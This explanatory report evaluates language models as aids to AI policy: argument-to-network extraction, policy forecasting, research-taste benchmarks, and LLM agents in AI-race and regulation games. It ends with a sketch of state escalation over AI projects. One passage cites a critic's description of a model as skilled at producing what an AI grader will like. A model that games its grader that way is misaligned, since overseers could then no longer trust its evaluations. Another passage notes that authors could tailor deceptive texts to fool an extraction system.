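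Nobody has measured how accurately AMTAIR reads an argument. Meyer suggests it would be useful at perhaps 70 to 80% structural accuracy, but that is a target, and the thesis describes its validation as preliminary. In the nearest thing to a test, Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, who are experienced in formal logic, separately turned a 2022 paper on near-term AI and existential risk into a network by hand, which took each of them four to six hours. They agreed almost perfectly on the main causes and effects, but some of their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points, because the paper uses phrases such as "may intensify" and gives few numbers.

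Meyer reports that AMTAIR processed the same paper in under two minutes. However, the appendix on the exercise, *Bucknall Case Study*, describes only what the system would probably do with the paper, and neither account gives a score. A two-minute draft saves time only if an expert can correct it quickly, and nobody has timed the corrections.

In one small demonstration, Meyer gave the system a textbook example about wet grass, in which "we usually don't run the sprinkler" when it rains. The system put the chance of the sprinkler running in the rain at 1%. Few people mean one time in a hundred by "usually don't", but 1% is the figure in a widely copied version of the example. This is a little worrying, because the language model may have taken the figure from its training data instead of estimating it from the text.

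### How a small misreading grows

Suppose an author argues that race pressure makes labs deploy AI unsafely, and that unsafe deployment leads to serious harm. Race pressure has a probability of 0.6. Unsafe deployment has a probability of 0.5 with race pressure and 0.2 without it. Serious harm has a probability of 0.3 after unsafe deployment and 0.05 otherwise.

The probability of unsafe deployment is then (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.38, and the probability of serious harm is (0.38 × 0.3) + (0.62 × 0.05) = 0.145, or 14.5%. A treaty that halves the probability of race pressure to 0.3 lowers the probability of unsafe deployment to 0.29 and that of serious harm to 12.25%, a reduction of 2.25 percentage points.

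A quicker way to get the same answer is to multiply the fall in race pressure (0.3) by the difference that race pressure makes to unsafe deployment (0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3) and by the difference that unsafe deployment makes to harm (0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25). If the AI misreads 0.5 as 0.7, the second number rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and the treaty's apparent benefit rises from 2.25 to 3.75 points. That is an increase of two-thirds, while the estimated risk rises by only about a fifth. The benefit changes more because it depends on differences between probabilities, which can be much smaller than the probabilities themselves, so the same error has a larger proportional effect.

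| What the AI does | Harm without treaty | Harm with treaty | Treaty's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything correctly | 14.5% | 12.25% | 2.25 points |
| Misreads 0.5 as 0.7 | 17.5% | 13.75% | 3.75 points |
| Finds no figure for unsafe deployment without race pressure, and fills in 0.5 | 17.5% | 17.5% | None |
| Misses the link from race pressure to unsafe deployment, but gets the overall 0.38 right | 14.5% | 14.5% | None |

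A missed link is the most dangerous of these errors because it leaves the estimate of risk exactly right. An official who compared the 14.5% with the author's own estimate would find nothing wrong, and would then conclude that the treaty was useless. Meyer expects AMTAIR to make such mistakes. The *Discussion* chapter gives the example of a sentence about economic incentives undermining technical solutions. The system might extract one claim about incentives and another about solutions, but lose the connection between them.

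This is a good reason for the human check between the two stages. A missing arrow is fairly easy to spot in an outline and almost impossible to spot in a final percentage. Misread probabilities are harder to catch, because careful people disagree about them too. If one reader put 0.35 where the example has 0.5, and another put 0.65, they would differ by no more than Johannes and Jelena Meyer did where they disagreed most, but they would value the treaty at 1.1 and 3.4 points respectively.

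Even a well-known argument can also be repeated with a wrong number. The six probabilities that Meyer lists for Carlsmith's argument in *Context and Theoretical Foundations* multiply to about 6.4%, not the 5% stated below them. The results differ because Carlsmith's original list has 0.4 twice, while Meyer's has one 0.4 and one 0.5. Because the argument is expressed in numbers, a reader can find this error with a calculator, which isn't possible with an essay.

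*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which came out of the MTAIR project, models both the disagreement between experts and the uncertainty in each expert's forecast. Meteorologists rarely differ as widely as 15% and 80% on the chance of rain, but gaps of that size are normal in estimates of AI risk. Giving officials a range is more honest than giving them a single figure, but it doesn't help them decide which expert to believe.

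The networks are more useful for finding out what a disagreement is about, and they can help with this even if nobody believes any of the percentages. Suppose a second author accepts every number in the example except one, and thinks that labs under race pressure deploy unsafely with probability 0.25 instead of 0.5. The treaty is then worth less than 0.4 points. The two authors might have argued for years about whether treaties work, when they actually disagree about whether competition is what makes labs careless, and they could look for evidence on that.

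Meyer recommends caution with politically contentious texts, which would include most of what Amodei and Sacks have written about pacing AI. Both have a stake in the result, and a writer who knows a machine will read an argument can tailor it to the machine. Meyer proposed testing AMTAIR on deliberately deceptive texts but did not run the test.

### Forecasting laws and their effects

A network extracted from an essay contains only the author's beliefs. Testing whether language models can predict what happens requires comparing their predictions with a record. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (September 2026) assembled PolicyCast, a dataset of 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses, for this purpose. They gave language models information about a policy and asked whether it would pass, whom it would affect, and whether each affected party would gain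 or lose.

The models were already old. The main ones were GPT-3.5 (a June 2023 version with training data up to September 2021), and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5, both from late 2024. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model from December 2026 would do, though the comparisons between methods may stay valid for longer.

Le and colleagues compared a small model trained for the task with much larger general-purpose models. They fine-tuned a small version of Qwen2.5, training it further on examples of the task with a single graphics card. The larger models had only written instructions and sometimes earlier cases. The models had to identify affected parties from 12 broad categories, such as model developers. Le and colleagues scored these choices by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards a model for finding the affected parties and penalises it for naming others. The small model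 scored 0.62, and the best large model scored 0.43. On whether the affected parties would gain or lose, the small model scored 0.85 on a similar measure, and the best large model scored 0.67.

The large models' main fault was listing too many affected parties, so an official would learn very little from their output. Without earlier cases to guide it, the large version of Qwen2.5 found 90% of the affected categories, but about three-quarters of the categories it listed were wrong.

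These results would be good news for a small ministry, which could afford such a specialised model, but many of the labels that counted as correct answers came from language models that had read expert analyses. The small model may therefore partly have learned to copy how those models label. On named organisations, where a human researcher had coded each case, fine-tuning raised the score for gains and losses only from 0.61 to 0.69. An expert's statement that a law will hurt chipmakers is also a forecast, so matching it perfectly doesn't show whether the chipmakers lost money.

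Le and colleagues also tested whether it was better to have the model consider all the parties together in a single prompt or to have a separate agent answer as each party. Across 153 policies and 34 types of party, all three main models were better at predicting who would gain or lose when given the single prompt.

| Model | One joint prompt | Separate agents | Separate agents after seeing each other's answers |
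|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 (large) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

More discussion among the agents did not improve their scores. In a smaller test on 20 policies, letting the Qwen2.5 agents message one another for 20 rounds lowered their score by 0.09. Formal debate did not lower scores, mainly because the agents hardly ever changed their answers.

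Le and colleagues think the joint prompt did better because it had the model consider all the parties together. That is plausible, but the joint prompt also asked for a neutral analyst's view, whereas each separate agent had to reason only from its own party's interests. The role-play itself may therefore have put the separate agents at a disadvantage. Role-play could still be useful in simulated games, where the aim is to see how parties react to one another, but a ministry that only wants a forecast should probably ask for one directly.

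It should also give the model precedents. Adding 16 earlier cases with their answers improved scores for eight of nine combinations of model and method. Longer descriptions of what each party does, wants and fears helped less reliably. They lowered the score for DeepSeek-V3's separate agents from 0.61 to 0.45, and adding the 16 cases then raised it to 0.72.

A simple rule predicted whether bills would pass better than a model did in a test by Le and colleagues. They used 99 bills whose fate was known, of which 38 had passed, and averaged the success rate on bills that passed with the rate on bills that failed. The model scored 0.80 when given the bill's text, while a rule predicting that US federal bills would fail and all others would pass scored 0.86. The rule benefits from the fact that Congress enacts very few AI bills (14 out of 558 in Le and colleagues' count). The model did worse even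 though its prompt included the same enactment rate.

Adding a list of earlier events raised the model's score to 0.89, slightly above the rule's. Le and colleagues audited the events in their dataset and found that 229 came from analyses published after the date of the bill. This may have inflated the score, because an analyst who already knows that a bill passed will tend to mention the events that helped it. A version with eight agents scored 0.96, but it used models trained after 64% of the bills, so their training data may have included the results.

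This problem gets worse as models improve. A model from late 2026 may forecast much better than one from 2021, which forecasts poorly but can be tested fairly, but the newer model has probably read what happened to most of these bills. Researchers can avoid this by asking current models about bills that nobody has voted on yet, sealing the answers and waiting for the outcomes. They would have plenty of policies to ask about, since 792 of the 1,233 that Le and colleagues audited were still pending. Most pending bills in Congress will die, though, so a forecaster should get credit only for doing better than a rule that predicts they all will.

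### What the agents had on their list

PolicyCast also tested what leads a simulated actor to change course. Le and colleagues took 121 cases in which an agent running on DeepSeek-V3 had accepted another agent's proposal. They returned the recipient to the same starting point and varied only what it read about the proposal. Another model, which was not shown what the recipient had read, judged whether the recipient took the proposed action.

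The recipient took the action in 5.8% of cases with no proposal, 35.5% with the other agent's full pitch, and 40.5% when the prompt named the action as an available option without arguing for it. The difference between the last two figures could easily be chance, but the arguments clearly added little beyond bringing the action to the recipient's attention.

Whoever writes the list of options therefore strongly influences the result, as can also happen when people do the choosing. The wording of other instructions also mattered. In a simulation of the 2022 American controls on chip exports, none of the agents' 77 coalitions linked American and Chinese actors. When the instructions asked the agents to include a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 coalitions did. A think tank could use the first run to argue that cooperation is hopeless, or the second to argue that it is well within reach.

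### Judging safety research

Many judgements in AI governance never get an answer as clear as whether a bill passes. For example, a government funding AI safety research has to choose between proposals, and it will never see what the rejected ones would have found. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can make this choice as experienced researchers do.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored one at least two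 points above the other. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that other researchers would agree with the researcher's choice 77% of the time.

Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and the worst model scored about 41%. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by roughly ten points either way, so almost all the models were indistinguishable from guessing. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at long practical tasks. Extra computation helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting.

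Part of the problem was that the models rewarded proposals for answering the question. Baig and colleagues had told both the people and the models not to focus on this, because a good proposal may go beyond the question. Fable 5 got 69% right when the two proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same set-up as its overall score, it got only about a quarter right when they answered the same one. Hiding the question improved the models' scores on those pairs by 17 points. A ministry that asks a model which of two plans better answers its call for proposals may have the same problem.

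Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities, by up to 25 points. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 models on 502 choices in research and engineering, and found that many changed their answers when the options were swapped. It counts a choice as correct only if the model gets it right in both orders.

A reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, and that Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. The time estimate is right, since each researcher had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them. That is too short to form a considered opinion on a four-month project, so the benchmark measures agreement with experts' quick impressions, and a model might be right to disagree with those.

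Baig and colleagues tested models released up to August 2026, and later ones may do better. But a more intelligent model does not necessarily have better judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but unwise, and very good at producing what an AI grader will like.

Two studies from the autumn are consistent with TASTE and do not rely on quick impressions. *rTaste* (2026) had models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, read a new paper, propose five cheap experiments, predict the results and choose the best experiment. Their predictions were better than a base rate, but there was no evidence that their choices were better than taking the first experiment they had written down. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, written from the literature up to 2025, with what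 researchers published in 2026. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. This is a problem for officials, who can usually judge little besides presentation.

### When nobody can check the answer quickly

In mathematics and software, a proof checker or a test can immediately reject a wrong answer, so a model can try a thousand times and keep whatever passes. There is no similarly quick check on whether a treaty will reduce harm, so asking a model repeatedly only produces more opinions. The scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on TASTE also suggest that a model's success at coding doesn't show that its opinions on policy are good.

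But human judgement is not a very high standard here. TASTE contains the easy cases, on which confident experts mostly agreed, and the models failed those. Baig and colleagues left out a much larger number of proposals on which the experts could barely agree, so nobody has shown that either people or models judge those well.

The recordings of the researchers' discussions suggest a sensible division of labour. About a quarter of the disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal or did not know about earlier work. An AI tool could point out such mistakes, and a person could confirm them in minutes. Another 44% arose because the researchers expected different results from a technique, or weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. A model can add another opinion on these questions, but nobody can quickly tell whether it is a good one.

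An official can test a model's advice without knowing the right answer to the question at hand. One test is to ask the same question with the options reversed, and ignore the advice if it changes. Another is to check whether the model does better than a crude rule on similar questions that have already been settled. Both tests can expose an unreliable model, but a model can pass them and still be wrong about the treaty.

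Meyer's networks could help by supplying predictions that can be checked sooner. In the invented example, nobody will ever observe the harm that the treaty prevented, but outsiders might observe whether unsafe deployments become less common. The network predicts that they will fall from 38% of releases to 29%. Even if everyone agreed on the old rate, it would take about 200 releases to detect that change by the usual statistical standards. Baig and colleagues tested 19 leading models released within less than a year, and at that pace 200 releases would take most of a decade.

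## Can language models stand in for AI companies, regulators and users?

The effects of a policy depend partly on how the parties react to one another. A lab's response to a speed limit, for example, depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Researchers have begun to study these reactions by having simulated actors play games as companies, regulators and users. Le and colleagues got better forecasts from one joint prompt than from separate agents. Separate agents could still be useful for studying these reactions if they can follow the game and behave somewhat like the parties they represent.

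### A race with a fast, unsafe option

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play an AI development race that Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had already run with people. In each round, two firms choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves a firm forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moves it one and a half. Each round also earns the firm some points:

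| Firm's move | If the rival plays Safe | If the rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe therefore brings a firm more points and more progress in every round, whatever its rival does. The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race takes nine rounds. The firm ahead at the end wins a 100-point prize, or the firms split it if they are level.

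The penalty for unsafe play comes only at the end of the race. The winner suffers a setback with probability p × n/T, where n is the number of rounds in which it played Unsafe, T is the length of the race, and p is a maximum risk of 0.10, 0.60 or 0.90 that the experimenter sets in advance. A setback cancels the winner's whole payoff, including points from earlier rounds. If firms tie, each faces its own risk of a setback. Losing firms face no such risk.

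Suppose the race lasts nine rounds. Two firms that always play Safe each earn 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the prize, for a total of 59. Two firms that always play Unsafe each earn 68, but each keeps its points only with probability 1 − p. A firm that always plays Unsafe against a Safe rival earns 121.6, which it also keeps only with probability 1 − p, and its rival gets 5.4.

| Expected payoff over nine rounds | p = 0.10 | p = 0.60 | p = 0.90 |
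|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always unsafe, against a safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always safe, against an unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe in one round, against a safe rival | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |

### Prisoner's dilemma or problem of trust?

If each firm has to choose one move for the whole race, the type of game depends on the maximum risk. At 0.10, both firms do better if both are unsafe, so the race is not a coordination failure from their point of view. People outside the firms might disagree, but the game leaves out any harm to them. At 0.60 and 0.90, a firm does better if it matches its rival, whether the rival is safe or unsafe. This is a stag hunt, or a problem of trust. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only when the maximum risk is between about 0.13 and 0.51, and none of the three levels in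 the experiments is in that range.

The last row of the table changes this, because at a maximum risk of 0.90, a firm that plays Unsafe in one round out of nine has only a 10% chance of a setback. It finishes half a step ahead of its safe rival and takes the entire prize, so it expects 99.4 points instead of the 59 it would get by staying safe too. If both firms do this, they tie and expect 54 each, while a firm that alone stays safe expects 8.6. These payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, so although abandoning safety altogether would be ruinous, each firm has a strong incentive to play Unsafe once.

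Whether a firm plays Safe therefore depends on how its rival responds. Suppose the rival starts with Safe and then copies the firm's previous move. If the firm plays Unsafe once, early on, and then returns to Safe, the rival catches up in the next round. The firm's expected score is then 54 points, lower than if it had always played Safe.

But the response has to come before the race ends. A firm that waits until round nine to play Unsafe gains about 40 points if the race ends there, which has a one in five chance, and loses at most 4.5 if the race continues and it returns to safety. So cheating late is worthwhile even against a rival that always retaliates. Fernández Domingos and Han found that starting safe and then copying was the only equilibrium at 0.90, but they compared just four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and copying after a safe or an unsafe start. They did not include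 a strategy of waiting until late in the race to make the first unsafe move.

This helps with a dispute about whether real AI races are prisoner's dilemmas. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that AI development plausibly is one, because each competitor does better by departing from a safety protocol, whatever the others do. Dasdan acknowledges that Katzke and Futerman argued in 2024 that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead, and that a formal model by Abraham and colleagues is a prisoner's dilemma for only part of its range. Dasdan does not claim to have proved that frontier AI meets the necessary conditions for a prisoner's dilemma.

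Both sides could be right about the same race if they have different violations in mind. Knowing that its rivals won't abandon safety work altogether may be enough to keep a lab from doing so. But a lab deciding whether to skip one test before a release faces a prisoner's dilemma, so reassurance won't be enough. Its rivals need inspections that can detect a small violation before that violation decides the race, which is a good argument for evaluators who work inside the lab.

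The incentive to play one unsafe round also depends heavily on the winner taking the whole prize. If the firms shared the prize in proportion to their progress, a single unsafe round at 0.90 would be worth 55.6 points, less than the 59 from staying safe. People who think the first lab to build a very powerful system will gain a decisive advantage should therefore worry more about small violations than people who expect several labs to share the market.

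The game's rule that losers never suffer a setback is unrealistic, because a real lab that came second with an unsafe system could still cause a disaster. Under this rule, a firm facing an always-unsafe rival at 0.90 can lose on purpose by playing Unsafe eight times and Safe once, and keep 16.6 points. If it played Unsafe every time, its expected score would be 6.8.

### How people ran the race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online, and 340 finished the experiment. After the first round, they played Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 0.10, and 56% of the time at both 0.60 and 0.90. The researchers had planned in advance to compare the two higher levels, and they found no difference. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured in an earlier task, did not predict their play either.

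Exploring the data afterwards showed that people were more likely to play Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with weaker evidence that falling behind had a similar effect. In the main analysis, an unsafe move by the opponent more than doubled the odds of an unsafe reply. The analysis planned in advance, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, gave a smaller effect that narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore come from pairs that were more reckless than others.

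An evolutionary model, in which simulated firms copy whichever strategies earn the most, had predicted a much sharper change with risk. At the model's main setting, almost all play is unsafe at the two lower levels of risk and almost none is unsafe at the highest. Fernández Domingos and Han got closer to the human results by making the firms much less sensitive to payoffs and more inclined to experiment.

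| Share of moves that were Unsafe | p = 0.10 | p = 0.60 | p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The figures for the language models come from Pham and colleagues, who had each model play against a copy of itself. Each model played only ten races at each level of risk, but the differences between models are far too large to be chance. A think tank would conclude that AI companies are naturally careful if it used GPT-5-nano, but reckless if it used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

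### Knowing the rules and losing the score

Before interpreting the results, Pham and colleagues checked whether a model could follow the game. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, 41 questions in several wordings and collected 685 answers. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and looked up a single round's payoff correctly every time. However, it worked out the current state of a race correctly in only 37% of cases, updated that state correctly after another round in 22%, and gave the right expected payoff in 17%.

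This model's answers to questions about the rules would have reassured anyone testing it, but it could still choose a move without having determined whether it was ahead. The software would accept that move, Safe or Unsafe, as valid and carry it into the next round.

To help the model, Pham and colleagues then gave it a card showing the immediate consequences of each possible pair of moves. Its unsafe play rose from 52% to 61%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap, and its average payoff did not improve. Hardly any first moves changed, and the differences mostly built up later, as each choice changed the situation the model faced next.

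The researchers also told eight different stories around the same rules and replaced the names Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. When P meant Safe, six of the stories changed how the model played compared with a plain version of the game, by as much as 34 percentage points, but none did when Q meant Safe. The model updated the state correctly only 12.5% of the time in this version, so its choices are not evidence of how a story might influence a company. However, the results show how easily a simulation could produce a false finding about policy. If a race between "licensed" firms looked safer than one between "unlicensed" firms, the researcher would need to swap the labels and run it again.

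None of the models in the table above took this check, which is an important gap. Nor did Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5, which Pham and colleagues also compared with people. These models are much more capable than Qwen2.5-7B and can surely add up steps of 1 and 1.5, but they may not do so before every move. Researchers could easily run a validity check on every model that a simulation uses.

Opus 5's play suggests that it did understand the incentives. It was unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk (0.10) and almost never at the highest (0.90), and its overall unsafe rate of one third suggests that it was also mostly safe at 0.60. This is sensible against a copy that will make the same choices, because two unsafe firms do slightly better than two safe ones at 0.10 and far worse at the other two levels. Opus 5 may therefore be a good guide to what a firm should do against a copy of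 itself, but it doesn't reflect what people do, since they were unsafe more than half the time even at 0.90.

### The missing reckless firm

A language model can also match people's average behaviour without reacting to opponents as people do. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe in 54% of the first five rounds, and people were unsafe in 56%. But when Pham and colleagues built statistical models to predict each population's next move, the opponent's last move supplied 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. For Claude Sonnet 5 the figure was 51%, close to that for people, but Sonnet 5 was unsafe only 22% of the time.

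The models also varied much less than people. Pham and colleagues sorted 760 records of play into 11 common patterns, leaving some unsorted. The people showed all 11 patterns, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three and all of Opus 5's fell into two.

This matters for AI policy because the least careful company may determine how a race goes. If one company in ten is reckless, a race among five companies has a 41% chance of including at least one reckless company. A simulation that uses the same cautious model for all five will never include one, however many times the researcher runs it.

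Giving the agents different personalities, the obvious remedy, lets the researcher largely decide the result. Moving from the most cautious to the most daring of six personality descriptions raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks barely correlated with unsafe play (−0.015). Telling a model that its chief executive likes risk works more like giving it an order than giving it a human temperament. To choose a realistic mix of personalities, the researcher would already need to know how reckless real companies are, which is much of what they ran the simulation to learn.

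Adding companies did not produce a simple pattern either. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16% of the time in races with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83% and 87%. The number of players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of an extra competitor.

### When users trust the regulator

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) gave language models three roles. A user decides whether to trust and adopt an AI system, a developer decides whether to comply with safety rules, and a regulator decides whether to enforce them. When the user adopts the system, the developer and the regulator each receive 4 points. The regulator's points represent funding that grows with the industry. A developer loses 0.5 points by complying, and a regulator that enforces the rules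 fines a developer 1.5 points for breaking them.

The researchers compared users who trust AI regardless of the regulator with users whose trust is conditional, who adopt AI only if the regulator has a reputation for enforcement. The table gives the payoffs when enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, with the developer's payoff first. The reward is what the government pays the regulator for catching a violation.

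| Developer and regulator | Users trust regardless | Users' trust is conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Complies, enforces | 3.5 and 3.5 | 3.5 and 3.5 |
| Complies, doesn't enforce | 3.5 and 4 | −0.5 and 0 |
| Violates, enforces | 2.5 and 3 + reward | 2.5 and 3 + reward |
| Violates, doesn't enforce | 4 and 4 | 0 and 0 |

If users trust unconditionally, a regulator can save money by doing nothing, and the developer can then save money by breaking the rules. Going after a violator is worthwhile for the regulator only if the reward is more than 1 point. If trust is conditional, a lax regulator would lose its funding because nobody would adopt the product, so the regulator enforces the rules and the developer does better by complying. But if enforcement costs 5 points and adoption brings in only 4, the regulator stops enforcing and nobody uses AI.

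The AI agents often departed from the theory's predictions. In single-round games where trust did not depend on enforcement, the theory usually predicts that users will trust, developers will be careless and regulators will not enforce the rules. The users GPT-4o played mostly refused to trust, its regulators enforced the rules more often than predicted, and its developers were sometimes careful and sometimes careless. When trust did depend on enforcement, GPT-4o's agents tended to trust, comply and enforce, even when enforcing the rules lost the regulator a point.

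Results with Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, were nearly the opposite. When enforcement was expensive and trust was unconditional, its agents usually cooperated. Conditional trust made them stop trusting, complying and enforcing, whether enforcement was cheap or expensive. A regulator using these simulations to decide whether to publish its inspection record would have reached opposite conclusions depending on the model.

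The two models behaved differently over ten rounds of play. The GPT-4o agents playing developers and regulators cooperated at first and then became less cooperative, while those playing users showed little trust throughout. Mistral Large's agents became less cooperative at first and then more cooperative again.

Buscemi and colleagues concluded that full trust encourages good behaviour and that conditional trust may damage it. They also concluded that linking trust to regulators' reputations appears to be key. These two conclusions are hard to reconcile, and the results of GPT-4o's single-round games contradict the first. The payoff table supports a clearer conclusion without any need for a language model: conditional trust helps when the regulator has the resources to enforce the rules.

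The researchers suggest that the agents mixed the payoffs with what they had learned from real debates about regulation, such as public distrust of institutions. If so, the agents could be more realistic than a payoff table, but this is only a hypothesis. Without a check like the one Pham and colleagues made, it is just as plausible that the agents misread the table. Both models are also old, and newer ones might behave quite differently.

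### Adding the media

Users need a way to learn whether a regulator does its job. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) added commentators, such as journalists, who recommend for or against adopting an AI system. A commentator can either guess or pay to investigate the developer or the regulator, and investigating guarantees a correct recommendation.

In the main examples, guessing is wrong half the time. If users follow the recommendations, investigating is better than guessing when it costs less than half the sum of the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong. With a penalty of 1, any reward is enough if investigating costs 0.5. If it costs 5, the reward must be more than 9, so expensive investigative journalism needs readers who greatly value accuracy.

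In theory, if commentators reliably investigate developers, their reports can replace enforcement, because users avoid unsafe products and developers therefore make safe ones. Balabanova and colleagues call this "soft" regulation. If commentators investigate regulators instead, enforcement is still necessary. The first result largely follows from the game's assumptions that the commentator is never wrong and that an exposed developer loses every customer. A reporter judging whether a frontier model is dangerous has a much harder job than the commentator in the game.

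The AI agents, again GPT-4o and Mistral Large, behaved partly as the theory predicted. Commentators investigated when the reward was high enough. When they investigated developers, developers mostly made safe products, and regulators, as predicted, mostly neglected enforcement. Regulators also mostly neglected enforcement when commentators investigated them instead, which the theory did not predict, and developers became less careful.

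The agents had to make these choices under poor conditions. The instructions listed 16 possible outcomes with four payoffs each and told the model to output only its choice, so it had to take account of 64 numbers without writing down any working. A person answering this way would probably make mistakes too. The instructions also called the moves "Option A" and "Option B", which was a sensible precaution against loaded words.

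### A simulation that planners came to trust

Language models have been more useful in emergency planning, where there are no rival labs. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with a university's emergency preparedness team. The first simulation had 100 agents that spread and misread official announcements online. The planners thought misinformation was important but did not trust the simulation, because they could not compare it with what happens in private chats during a real emergency.

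The researchers turned to the university's annual graduation ceremony, which anyone can watch. The planners immediately noticed omissions from the early versions, including aisles, volunteers and people with disabilities. Li and colleagues then watched the real ceremony in May 2025 and saw that more than half of those attending were family or friends, and that students trying to find them caused the worst congestion.

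The final version had about 13,000 agents. GPT-4.1 made their decisions and wrote their messages, while ordinary software with fixed rules moved them around the stadium. One planner said the simulated crowd took about 20 minutes to leave after a normal ceremony, as the real one did. This match gave the team enough confidence to simulate emergencies that nobody had observed.

In a simulated storm, opening an unused exit cut the time to evacuate 80% of the crowd by 23%. The planners had expected moving the volunteers to help, but it made little difference. The team changed its volunteer training and wrote separate procedures for different kinds of emergency. The proposal to open the exit went to a feasibility review, as changes to the building normally do.

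Li and colleagues suggest that such simulations are most likely to be worthwhile when the situation is normal, recurring and observable, and when planners can change something about it themselves and discuss the results in practical terms. They consider national security strategy a poor fit, which is a reason for caution when simulating a crisis between states.

The success was also fairly modest. Nobody has tested whether the new procedures make an evacuation safer. The researchers never observed a crowd under real threat or compared their system with a conventional crowd simulation. The benefit of the extra exit probably depends mostly on the layout of the stadium, so a program without a language model might have found it too. The language model contributed by letting agents look for their families and react to the wording of an announcement, but the researchers learned how much families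 mattered from the planners and the real ceremony.

The AI race does not meet the first two of these conditions. Outsiders rarely see how a lab decides to skip a safety test, and no single planner can change the behaviour of all the competitors. It might still be useful to show the game to people who work at labs and ask what is wrong with it, since the planners' complaints were among the most valuable results of the early simulations. Someone would soon object, for example, that the loser of a race can also cause a disaster.

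A regulator's handling of incident reports is much better suited to simulation. Reports arrive regularly, staff know how long past ones took to reach someone who could act, and the regulator can change who reads them first. A simulation could start with last year's reports. If it could not reproduce that year's delays, staff would have good reason to ignore it.

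## Can simulated crises show how a dispute over AI would escalate?

No crisis between states over AI has happened yet, so nobody can check a simulated one against a real one. But a well-known account describes how such a crisis might unfold.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if a state sees a rival close to building an AI system far more capable than any other, it may sabotage the project or threaten to. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) The rival could lose control of the system, which would endanger every state, or keep control and might then be able to dictate terms to the rest. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Under MAIM, no state would dare make an open bid for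 dominance, because its rivals would sabotage it. They think MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

### From spying to missiles

The escalation pathway starts with espionage, since a state has to know about a project before it can attack it. Covert sabotage of training runs comes next, then open cyberattacks, and finally missile strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar ladder, which includes secretly corrupting a rival's model and attacking its supply of AI chips. It adds that the threat alone might be enough to make states hold back. The other side could misread any of these steps:

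| Step | What one state does | What the other might take it for |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Copies plans and logs from a rival's lab | Theft, a check on whether the rival is keeping its word, or preparation for an attack |
| Covert sabotage | Makes a training run fail | An ordinary fault |
| Open cyberattack | Shuts down a data centre and admits it | A limited warning, or the first move in a war |
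| Strike | Destroys the data centre | An attack on the whole country |

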